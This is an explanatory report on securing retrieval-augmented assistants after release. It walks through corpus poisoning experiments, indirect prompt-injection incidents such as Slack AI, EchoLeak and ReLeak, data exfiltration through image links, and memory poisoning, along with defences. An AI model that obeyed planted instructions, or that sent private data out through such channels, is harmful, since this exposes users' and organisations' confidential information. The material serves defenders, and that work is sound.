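# Monitoring and securing retrieval-augmented generation systems after release: technical signals, controls and legal duties

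## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what changes in it after release?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question, usually citing the source documents. Organisations use RAG because a language model alone can draw only on its training data, which leaves out their private files and anything that happened after training ended. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

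The document collection, or corpus, keeps changing after release as people add, withdraw and rewrite files. A system that passed its tests in March can therefore give different answers in September, even if the model has not changed.

In an invented but typical case, a software company sells a city benefits office an assistant that helps caseworkers judge whether applicants are eligible for housing aid. Its corpus holds 200,000 passages from laws, circulars (a ministry's instructions on applying the laws) and notes on earlier cases. Caseworkers ask the assistant 5,000 questions a day.

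### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software collects the documents, converts PDFs, web pages and tables into clean text, and keeps details such as headings, dates and authorship with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this sequence. The software then cuts the text into passages, the units that the system stores and retrieves. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Some systems let neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary is more likely to stay intact. Where the text is cut can matter a good deal. If a circular grants housing aid to students in one sentence and lists the exceptions in the next, a cut between the two lets the system retrieve the first sentence without the exceptions.

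Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts have similar lists. The passages and their embeddings form the index, the searchable copy of the corpus. Many systems also have a keyword index, because a caseworker who types a paragraph or case number wants that exact string, not similar text.

Now suppose a caseworker asks whether a lodger's rent counts towards household income. The retriever, the component that selects passages, embeds the question with the same embedding model and applies one rule:

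R_k(q) = the k passages c in the index C with the highest sim(e(q), e(c))

Here q is the question, e(·) is the embedding of a text, and sim is a measure of closeness. Lewis and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The value of k is small. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used passages of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), embeddings of 384 numbers, and a k between two and five. If the benefits assistant runs with k = 5, then 199,995 of its 200,000 passages do not influence the answer about the lodger.

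Some systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the retrieved passages before the language model receives them. The retriever has compared only lists of numbers, which is fast but fairly crude. The reranker compares the question with the text of the passages, and the system passes only some of them to the language model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a pipeline whose reranker is a language model trained specifically for ranking.

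Finally, the system puts the remaining passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer. The model can sometimes answer correctly even if the right passage is missing, so Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) slightly overstate the general rule in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* when they write that it "cannot compensate". Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly, on one standard set, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably because the model had learned the fact in training. But those questions were about public knowledge. The model has no such training to draw on for a city's case notes or a circular that the ministry issued last month.

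### How an index differs from training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The parameters then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The index is plain text stored beside the model. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as data that a system receives or acquires and on which it bases an output. On a plain reading, a retrieved passage fits the definition of input data much better than that of training data.

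Lewis and colleagues called this kind of memory "human-writable" and tested it with two indexes, one built from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and the other from December 2018. They asked the same model, without retraining it, who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates. Accuracy was 70% for 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% for 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. It fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

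They presented the result as an advantage, and it is one, because an office can update its assistant by replacing files. The result also means that whoever controls the index largely controls the answers. The test shows the effect at its most extreme, though, because every fact in it had changed and every question followed one template.

An edit takes effect at the first retrieval after it reaches the index, and the delay before it gets there depends on the product. Microsoft re-indexes an updated document for its Copilot assistant immediately but picks up new files on shared sites once a day. Customers of Amazon's managed RAG service had to start each update by hand or build their own scheduler until September 2026, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) announced daily, weekly and monthly schedules. A benefits office that updates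 weekly could keep quoting a withdrawn circular for most of a week.

Testing does not follow the index either. The developer of a language model tests the model without ever seeing the benefits office's documents. The software company can test the whole assistant before release, but its tests reach only those passages that its test questions happen to retrieve. Kim and colleagues measured how few that is. They define coverage as

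CC(T) = (number of different passages that the questions in T retrieve at least once) / (number of passages in the index)

where T is the set of test questions. On five medical and financial collections, with k = 3, they ran every question they had, between 1,709 and 9,813 per collection. Coverage ended between 13% and 38%. The medical figure, 25%, is the most telling, because there a language model had written the questions specifically to hit passages that earlier questions had missed.

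At the benefits office, a thousand test questions with k = 5 can retrieve at most 5,000 of the 200,000 passages in the index, or 2.5%. Covering them all would take at least 40,000 questions. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, as Kim and colleagues point out, since some passages are boilerplate that no caseworker will ever need. But it means that real users will be the first to encounter most of the index, and the next update will add passages that no test has covered.

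### Who can write to the index

Anyone who can add text to a source that the system indexes can change the index, often without knowing that it exists. The benefits office's staff do this whenever they file a case note. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which concerns an assistant for engineers who repair computer systems, assumes an attacker who never reaches the machine running the model and only edits what feeds it: a wiki with many editors, a repository of repair instructions, or a pipeline that indexes support tickets. People outside the organisation may also add text to the index, such as a customer who files a complaint or an applicant for housing aid whose letter a caseworker copies into the file.

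Microsoft indexes each user's mailbox for Copilot, so a stranger can also add text to that index by sending an email. The damage is limited because mailbox content goes only into that user's index, not the one the whole organisation shares. Connectors, which pull in material from outside sources, do feed the shared index. Web crawlers let almost anyone add text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) assumes, as a realistic scenario, that attackers can insert text into a corpus built from public sites such as Wikipedia, even if they cannot read or delete anything else in it.

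The assistant's own writing can also become a source. When a caseworker files a note that the assistant drafted, the next update adds it to the index. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, studied this loop at a marketing firm. They had a model answer a question from web pages, expanded its answer into an article, added the article to the pages and asked again, over many rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. It also cited its own articles more often than other pages of equal quality. The findings apply only partly to a benefits office, because the questions had no single correct answer (the best restaurants in a city, for example) and two of the three designs assumed that the search would find the new article. Consistent answers are desirable for a question of law, but the danger is that the assistant will retrieve a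 wrong draft and treat it as evidence for the same error.

Many systems are less open and retrieve from a fixed set of sources that the operator chose in advance and few people can change, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes. The benefits office's system falls somewhere in between. Its laws and circulars come from a handful of official publishers, but its case notes contain words from anyone who has ever applied.

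Under the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the software company is the provider, because it develops the assistant and markets it under its own name. The benefits office is the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its own authority in professional work. The Act attaches its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which it classifies by use or product type. Judging eligibility for essential public benefits is a high-risk use because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, people who apply for help such as housing assistance typically depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority. The benefits assistant is probably high-risk too, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* includes in this class a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. A chatbot that only supplies existing facts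 can be exempt.

### Attack, ageing and drift

A released system can go wrong because somebody attacks it or because it ages. An attacker plants or alters content so that the retriever picks it up and the answer changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this requires no access to the model or to the prompt that the user sees. Ageing can make a correct passage stale, for example when the law changes and nobody updates the index. Drift is a change over time in the questions, the corpus, the embeddings or the model that alters what the system retrieves or answers. For instance, caseworkers may start asking about a new kind of aid in words that the older documents never use, or the company may switch to a newer language model that handles the same passages differently.

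A user may be unable to tell an attack from an outdated index or a change in ranking caused by new documents. Suppose a caseworker asks for the monthly income limit for a two-person household, and the assistant answers €1,900 when the correct figure is €2,100. Someone may have added a forged circular with the lower figure to the corpus. Or €1,900 may have been last year's limit, and nobody has updated the index since. Or the index may contain the current circular, but the system retrieves only five passages, and staff have filed thousands of notes on single applicants, whose limit is €1,900, pushing the circular from third place to ninth. In each case the caseworker sees much the same thing, a fluent answer with a wrong figure and a citation to a document that looks right.

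The cause is the retrieval rule, which ranks each document by its similarity to the question, "whether or not that document is actually true" (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *TriShieldRAG*). Automatic scoring has the same problem. A common score, faithfulness, is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support, so an answer that repeats the forged circular or last year's circular scores a perfect 1. The score might drop only for the crowded-out circular, if the judge notices that the notes concern single applicants.

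Reading the passages does not always show whether they are genuine and current either, because a competently forged circular or an expired one can look like a valid one. Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on the security of these systems and found that attacks have moved towards fluent text that fits the surrounding corpus, while many defences still rely on planted text looking odd.

The right repair depends on the cause of the fault. Updating the index from the source files fixes a stale passage but doesn't help a circular that is ranked ninth. An update can even restore the forged circular after someone has deleted it from the index, if the file is still in the source folder. AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* warns that the next synchronisation can overwrite changes made only in the index.

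## How does index poisoning work, and how little does it take?

Index poisoning means planting content in the corpus that the retriever will select and the language model will use in its answer. Suppose someone wants the benefits assistant to give €1,900 as the monthly income limit for a two-person household, when the correct figure is €2,100. They first have to get a forged circular into the corpus. Then, when a caseworker asks about the limit, the retriever has to pick a passage from the forgery, and the model has to use its figure instead of the one in the genuine circular.

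Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the two requirements as conditions. For a question q, a planted passage p and the answer a* that the attacker wants, they amount to this:

Retrieval condition: p is in R_k(q) when the retriever searches the index C with p added to it

Generation condition: LLM(q, p) = a*

The second line means that the model gives the attacker's answer when p is the only passage it receives. A real prompt will contain other passages too, but Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside others. An attacker can also check this condition easily by trying the passage on any language model, without using the target system.

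### Why the two conditions come apart

The conditions for getting a passage retrieved and for changing the model's answer can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank first, because no text is more similar to the question, but it would answer nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore split each planted passage into two parts, one that matches the question and one that carries the false claim, and worked on each separately.

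The researchers tested the two parts of a poisoned passage separately. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answered from Wikipedia, passages that only repeated the question took all five retrieval slots, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Passages with only the false claim succeeded 69% of the time, although the retriever found just under half of them. Passages with both parts succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the false claim alone reached 100%. A paragraph on the right subject is often similar enough to the question to be retrieved without repeating it.

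The attacker in these tests knows the question but cannot read the corpus or query the assistant's language model. If the retriever is a public model, as many are, the attacker can download it, measure how similar a passage is to the question and adjust the wording. Otherwise the attacker must rely on the question's own words. Access to the retriever made little difference, so keeping the choice of retriever secret is weak protection. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 97% either way, and on HotpotQA it was slightly higher without the retriever (99%) than with it (94%).

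### Five passages among millions

*PoisonedRAG* reports that five planted passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed in corpora of 2.7 million passages (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO, made up of web documents). Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions in each corpus. Without access to the retriever, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions that got the attacker's answer) was between 88% and 99% across eight language models. The February 2024 version of the paper had already reported a 97% success rate on Natural Questions.

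A planted passage competes only with the few passages closest to the question, so five can be enough even in a corpus of 2.7 million. The system in these tests retrieved five passages per question, and in most tests the attacker's passages took nearly every place, so the model rarely received a correct one. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test shows whether a model follows the text it receives, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. The objection is fair, but flooding the prompt with planted passages is still a real way to attack a system.

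The success of a poisoning attack depends on how often the corpus states the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, mostly with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. *PoisonedRAG*, without access to the retriever, had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. They attributed the difference from the original 97% mainly to the change of language model, since Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. When they added passages that gave the correct answer in other words, the success rate fell to 11% with a medium number of additions and to 3% with a large number.

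In the original corpus, most questions retrieved only one correct passage, which left four places open. Retrieving more passages did not help there, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant. The enlarged corpora had correct passages to fill those places. A benefits office's corpus is probably more like the original, since a ministry tends to state a limit in only one circular.

### One passage instead of five

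An attacker who can plant only one passage has to get the model to favour it over the correct passage, which will usually be in the prompt as well. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks under this limit. The *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time. The paper's own attack, which presents the false answer as a recent change to a fact that used to be true, succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four models.

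The wording of a planted passage mattered more than its rank. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under *PoisonedRAG* and only 47% under *ToxicRAG*, yet *ToxicRAG* succeeded about twice as often or more.

These percentages need to be discounted heavily, because the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters and the indexes were very small. The Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, one for each question, so almost half of it was planted. The MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages, and success was lowest there, at 61% to 63%. Lu and colleagues warn against reading their results as measurements on full corpora.

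Korn's test better shows what one passage can do. It used GPT-5-mini, with ten passages retrieved for each question from the full Wikipedia corpus of about 2.68 million. It included 921 questions for which the retriever normally found a correct passage. Korn compared two kinds of planted passage. One stated the wrong answer in an encyclopedic style. The other also contained the question and dismissed the correct answer as outdated.

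The results for a plain RAG system, which retrieves once and answers once, show how the two conditions combine:

attack success ≈ share of planted passages retrieved × share believed once retrieved

For the ordinary passage this gives 61.5% × 52.1%, or about 32%. The measured rate was 32.8%, presumably because the model sometimes gave the wrong answer without seeing the passage. The passage designed to persuade was retrieved close to 100% of the time and succeeded 83% of the time. Korn attributes 32 percentage points of the 50-point difference in success to more persuasive wording and 18 to better retrieval. Even a false passage with no tricks in it, which an honest mistake could produce, misled the system on about a third of the questions.

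### What rerankers, graphs and agents change

Many working systems contain more than a retriever and a model. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a reranker that chose five of the retriever's top hundred passages. They trained it only on ordinary questions and documents, not on attacks. On Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, it cut the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack from 72.6% to 34.8%.

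Part of this protection came from Yang and colleagues appending the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which an ordinary installation may not do. This cancels the advantage of a planted passage that already contains the question. They then built an attack against the reranker. With five planted passages, it brought the success rate back to 72.2%, and with one it reached 58.6% on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. This attack assumes access to the reranker, but a simpler version without that access reached 63.0% with five passages. The models were again small, and Llama3-8B answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly even without an attack.

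Graph-based retrieval hinders poisoning in a different way. Software first extracts people, things and relations from the documents and links them in a graph, so the language model receives reorganised facts instead of the attacker's text. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded on average 79.8% of the time against plain RAG. Against Microsoft's GraphRAG, the rate was 40.1% in local search, which retrieves individual items from the graph, and 10.7% in global search, which uses summaries of groups of items. A planted claim with no links to the rest of the graph tends to end up in a small, isolated group that the system ranks low.

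*KEPo* gets around this by inventing a history that connects real facts to the false claim, which appears as the latest event. This raised the attack's success rate to 72.2% in local search and 31.7% in global search. On one of the three question sets, however, its success rate in global search was only 10.3%, slightly below that of an older attack. Graphs seem to offer real protection against attacks designed for plain text, but rather less against an attacker who knows the system uses a graph.

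Korn kept the language model fixed and changed how the system used it. In an agentic system, the model chooses its own searches and can search more than once. In a debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then exchange arguments. A recursive system gives the model every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and lets it write code to sort through them. The two attack columns cover only questions that the same system answered correctly without an attack.

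| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of an ordinary false passage | Success of a persuasive false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agentic system is the most practical improvement in this table. It took a median of 11.0 seconds per question, against 6.4 for plain RAG and 79.5 for the recursive system, and an ordinary false passage rarely misled it. But when the persuasive passage misled it, 63% of its wrong answers repeated the attacker's claims about outdated sources and newer data, compared with 34% for plain RAG. A caseworker reading such an answer would see the attacker's argument as well as the wrong figure.

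The recursive system resisted poisoning best, but Korn cannot tell whether it reasoned better or whether one false passage has less influence among 2,600 than among ten. The debate system often failed to commit to an answer even on clean data, and Korn's version differed from the original design, so its results are weak evidence about debate systems in general.

### From the test bench to a live index

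All the success rates so far depend on the attacker knowing the question in advance. That is less realistic for a general chatbot than for a benefits office, where anyone can guess that caseworkers will ask about income limits. The exact wording is harder to guess, and it affects whether the attack works. When Zhang and colleagues tested a chat system that rewrites each question based on the conversation so far, the attacks were less effective because the planted passages matched the original question, not the rewritten one.

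Attacks can also be designed without a known question. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers cover attacks on unknown future questions or on records that the attacker discovers along the way. Results were erratic when Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks meant to make the system refuse any question containing a chosen word, such as a company's name. On Natural Questions, the attacks succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time. The attack that reached 99% requires knowledge of both the corpus and the retriever, and it failed completely on another question set.

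Almost all the tests use questions with short factual answers, because researchers can score those automatically. This probably makes the attacks look more effective than they would be on other questions. Korn found that correct answers had a median length of 15 characters for questions on which all four systems were vulnerable, and 56 characters for questions that resisted attack. A legal assessment of a complicated household may therefore be harder to falsify than these figures suggest, but an income limit may not be, because it is a very short answer.

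The age and size of the models tested could also make the attacks look stronger than they are today. The original tests used PaLM 2 and GPT-4, several of the 2026 papers used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, and even the GPT-5-mini that Korn used is a small model. Where researchers have compared models, better ones have helped only a little. Across the ten models Zhang and colleagues tested, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded between 54% and 76% of the time. A Claude model resisted some attacks clearly better than the other models did, but the strongest single-passage attacks still succeeded against it at least about 80% of the time. These results don't show how well the largest models of late 2026 would resist the attacks.

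Poisoning may succeed more often when the index holds private documents. A model can check a passage from Wikipedia against what it learned in training, but it cannot do the same for a new circular. The published figures could therefore understate the danger for an office like this one, although none of these papers tests that directly.

The most important assumption is that the attacker can write to the corpus. The experiments begin with the planted passage already there, and Lu and colleagues say they did not examine whether a particular system would let an attacker add it. Their success rates apply only when the passage is already in the corpus, so an office cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

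Planting documents is easier when an assistant reads the open web, and Zou and colleagues mention fake news sites and biased product recommendations as examples. There is little evidence on how often this works outside the laboratory. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but it does not count how many people have done so or how many answers changed as a result. Druck and Smith's simulations, in which a model came to favour its own articles, are closer to what a company promoting itself would do, but they measured citations and repetition, not false answers.

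### The forged circular and its five places

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office asks for the income limit for a two-person household, and the assistant retrieves the five passages most similar to the question. Without the attack, these would be the genuine circular, with a similarity of 0.83, and four notes on earlier cases, at 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. A passage from the forged circular scores 0.81, so it ranks second and displaces the note at 0.77. The forged passage only had to outscore the fifth-best passage in an index of 200,000, not the genuine circular.

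The model now has one passage that gives €2,100 and one that gives €1,900. If the three remaining notes concern single applicants, whose limit really is €1,900, then four of the five passages contain the attacker's figure. A model that fails to distinguish between the household types may treat those notes as confirmation. In Korn's plain RAG system, an ordinary false passage determined the answer slightly more than half the time once the retriever had found it, even without such accidental support.

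If five forged passages all score above 0.83, the genuine circular drops out of the prompt, and nothing left there contradicts the forgeries. If the office also indexes the ministry's leaflet, the annex with the table of limits and a training note, which all give €2,100, the genuine figure can appear in four of the retrieved passages. A single forgery is then much less likely to change the answer.

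The 32% success rate is the share of questions, each with its own planted passage, on which the attack worked. It does not mean that a third of the caseworkers would get the wrong limit. The retriever ranks passages the same way each time it receives the same words, so one forgery aimed at one question tends either to work on most days or to fail on most days. If caseworkers ask about this limit 40 times a day in similar words, one successful forgery could produce close to 40 wrong answers a day until somebody removes it.

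It would be easier to poison the index through an applicant's letter in a case file than through a forged circular. An applicant would claim that the limit is higher than it is. They also couldn't check how the letter affected the assistant's answer, because they see only the decision on their claim.

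## How can retrieved text hijack the assistant or expose private data?

An applicant's letter can add a false income limit to the index. It can also add an instruction, such as a request in white type on a white page for details from other people's files. If the retriever selects that passage and the model follows the instruction, the office has suffered an indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction reaches the model through a document rather than from the caseworker.

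This is possible because a language model receives everything in one stream of text. The software assembles roughly this:

prompt = developer's instructions + passages c_1 … c_k + question q

Database software lets a programmer send a command separately from the data it works on, so text in the data cannot turn into a command. Prompts have no such separation, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that nobody can check free-form language against a fixed format as strictly as structured input. Training can make a model favour the developer's text, so PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* goes a little too far in saying that a model "cannot distinguish" the developer's instructions from the rest of the prompt. Still, this trained preference is much less reliable than keeping commands and data separate.

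An injected instruction can affect more than a planted fact can, and it works as long as the model follows it. A planted fact affects answers on its own subject, and the model has to accept it as true. An instruction can affect anything the model can access or do, including the other passages in the prompt, the conversation so far and any tools the assistant can use. Fact-checking the corpus will not find injected instructions, because they make no claim to check.

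### Slack AI and a channel with one member

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. For each user, it searches their private channels and all public channels, even those they never joined. In August 2024 PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated how a colleague could abuse this. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. The victim had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. It showed the victim an error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker's server.

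The attacker could not read the private channel and did not need to know the key. The citation did not reveal the attack either, because in the demonstration it pointed only to the victim's own channel.

Slack at first replied that the evidence was insufficient, because every member of a workspace may search its public channels. Slack was right that the victim was allowed to read both messages, but it missed that the damage came from putting them in one prompt. PromptArmor published its account on 20 August. Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day, described the conditions for the attack as "very limited and specific", and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The conditions were narrow, since the attacker needed an account in the same workspace and a victim who clicked, as SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* explains.

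### EchoLeak and the unopened email

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a planted email extract data from the recipient's assistant. Copilot answers from a user's emails, files and chats, and anyone can send that user an email. Microsoft keeps each mailbox in its owner's index, but that does not limit what a planted email can extract.

Aim Security, a security company, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The sender did not know what the victim would ask, so the email was long enough for the software to split it into many passages, each presented as a guide to a different office subject, such as staff leave. A question on any of these subjects could then retrieve the instructions. To get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, the email addressed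 them to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

The instructions had Copilot put the most sensitive information it could see into an image's web address, and the data was sent out when the user's browser automatically tried to load the image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request.

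Anything in the model's prompt could leak this way, including earlier conversation and retrieved emails and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, lists no exploitation in an assessment from 14 June 2025. It also gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which differ mainly on whether the attack crossed a security boundary. Microsoft's score seems more accurate, since a stranger's email could reach internal files.

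Aim's accounts conflict on whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have done so, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would hamper a benefits office, because much of what caseworkers need to search is letters from outside.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, which is somewhat overstated because no attacker is known to have used it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, saw it as an extended version of an attack already demonstrated on a dozen products. Its main advance was that it worked without the victim clicking anything.

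### New exits in 2026

The same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when its user asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's filter stopped none of them. One sent data out through an image that Microsoft's Bing fetched. Another had Copilot save a document containing a link that Microsoft's background software later followed. The third ran code in an environment that was supposed to have no network access.

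Microsoft patched the three ReLeak flaws between 17 September and 15 November, the last nearly three months after Cato had finished reporting them. ReLeak was research, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls it a "campaign". Cato says it knows of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

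Some leaks from an assistant start outside its index, so a clean corpus would not prevent them. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes stealing data from Copilot with a single click, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attack arrived in a crafted link on a genuine Microsoft domain. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo that also depended on a crafted link, which Atlassian fixed.

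The absence of known victims is at most weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because they leave little for a user to notice. Warnings about them are also weak evidence of how often they happen, since the companies that publicise them mostly sell protection against them. At least one case has occurred outside a laboratory. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud will stop sending AI agents prompts that seek local data and operating instructions, which it had used as an anti-abuse measure. Because the company was policing its own service, the case is weak evidence about attacks by thieves.

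### Closing the way out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The benefits assistant needs its case files, and those files contain applicants' letters, so its ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to remove.

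The software company can start by having the assistant display plain text, with no images and no links written by the model. The surrounding software can still add a link to each cited document, because it retrieved the passages. A list of approved sites is weaker protection, because an approved site is safe only if it will not pass requests on to others. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got data out through Microsoft's own services. Chat programs such as Slack also automatically fetch any posted link to show a preview, which can deliver the data before anyone clicks (Willison, 2024). An assistant that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

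Each tool an assistant can use needs its own limits. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file made Rovo open the attacker's web address with company documents attached to it. This worked even with web search switched off, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and found it still open more than two months later. Customers should therefore test what each setting disables. A sound rule would let the assistant open only addresses from a fixed list or ones the user typed, and never an address the model composed.

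Human approval suits actions with consequences, such as sending an email or changing a case record. Rovo opened the address without requiring approval. But approval would have done little against EchoLeak, because loading an image does not look like an action, and in the Slack attack the victim, by clicking, in effect approved something they had misunderstood. An approval screen helps only if it shows exactly what will be sent and where, and appears rarely enough that staff still read it.

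Filters and labels are meant to stop the injected instruction earlier. Reddy and Gujral propose marking external text in the prompt and telling the model never to follow commands inside the marks. They believe that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but they did not test the design, and it works only if the model obeys that rule. Ravia points out that good collections of real injected instructions are scarce, so a classifier used as a filter has few examples to learn from, and that an instruction worded as a polite request to a human reader looks like ordinary office mail.

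Even when every route for leaking data is blocked, an injected instruction can still make the assistant's answer wrong. For example, a caseworker could read that an applicant's documents are complete when they are not.

### Memory as a second index

Some assistants have a memory, where they save notes from one conversation to use in later ones, such as a user's preferences or a fact about the organisation. The software stores and retrieves these notes much as it does passages, but the assistant writes them itself, and often nobody reads them.

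TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption in which hidden text names a false company as the official emergency booking provider, and saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The delay occurs because the saved entry has no effect until somebody asks a question similar enough to retrieve it. By then, the user has no reason to connect the answer with the web page.

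O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, contrasts memory poisoning with prompt injection, which she describes as a threat only while a session is active. That is true of text pasted into a chat, but a malicious letter in a RAG index stays there until someone removes it. In practice, the two attacks differ in how they are cleaned up, because deleting the letter and updating the index removes the passage but leaves any note the assistant made from it.

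The best-known measurement of memory poisoning comes from MINJA, an attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker has no access to the memory store, but asks ordinary-looking questions that lead the assistant to save a harmful record. The attack matters most where several people share one memory. TechRadar reports that it planted the record more than 95% of the time and succeeded as a whole more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures come from idealised conditions, as a January 2026 paper on health-record assistants objected, and all three models are now old. But memory poisoning has also worked on a commercial product. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the security company Varonis combined it with malicious links to make Copilot leak data. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

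Forcepoint suggests storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The score rises if an entry contains phrases meant to govern future behaviour or names a supplier that has not appeared before. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user decides. These checks would probably catch the false booking company, but they would be less likely to catch a plausible entry that contradicts nothing and mentions nobody new, such as a wrong deadline for appeals. Since a benefits office's facts should come from the circulars, it can avoid most of the problem by limiting memory to matters of style and giving every entry an expiry date.

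### Leaks that need no hijacking

An assistant can expose private data while working exactly as its designers intended. The retrieval rule ignores who is asking. If the index includes personnel files, a caseworker who asks about sick leave may receive a colleague's medical certificate. The remedy is to include the user u in the rule:

R_k(q, u) = the k passages c in C that u may read with the highest sim(e(q), e(c))

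Some systems retrieve passages first and then remove those the user may not read. If a caseworker may read a fifth of the index, and permissions are unrelated to rank, on average only one in five retrieved passages remains. The answer gets worse, and someone will be tempted to loosen the permissions. Filtering by permission before ranking avoids this. In either case, the software has to check permissions before the model sees the text, because a model may reveal a secret even when instructed not to.

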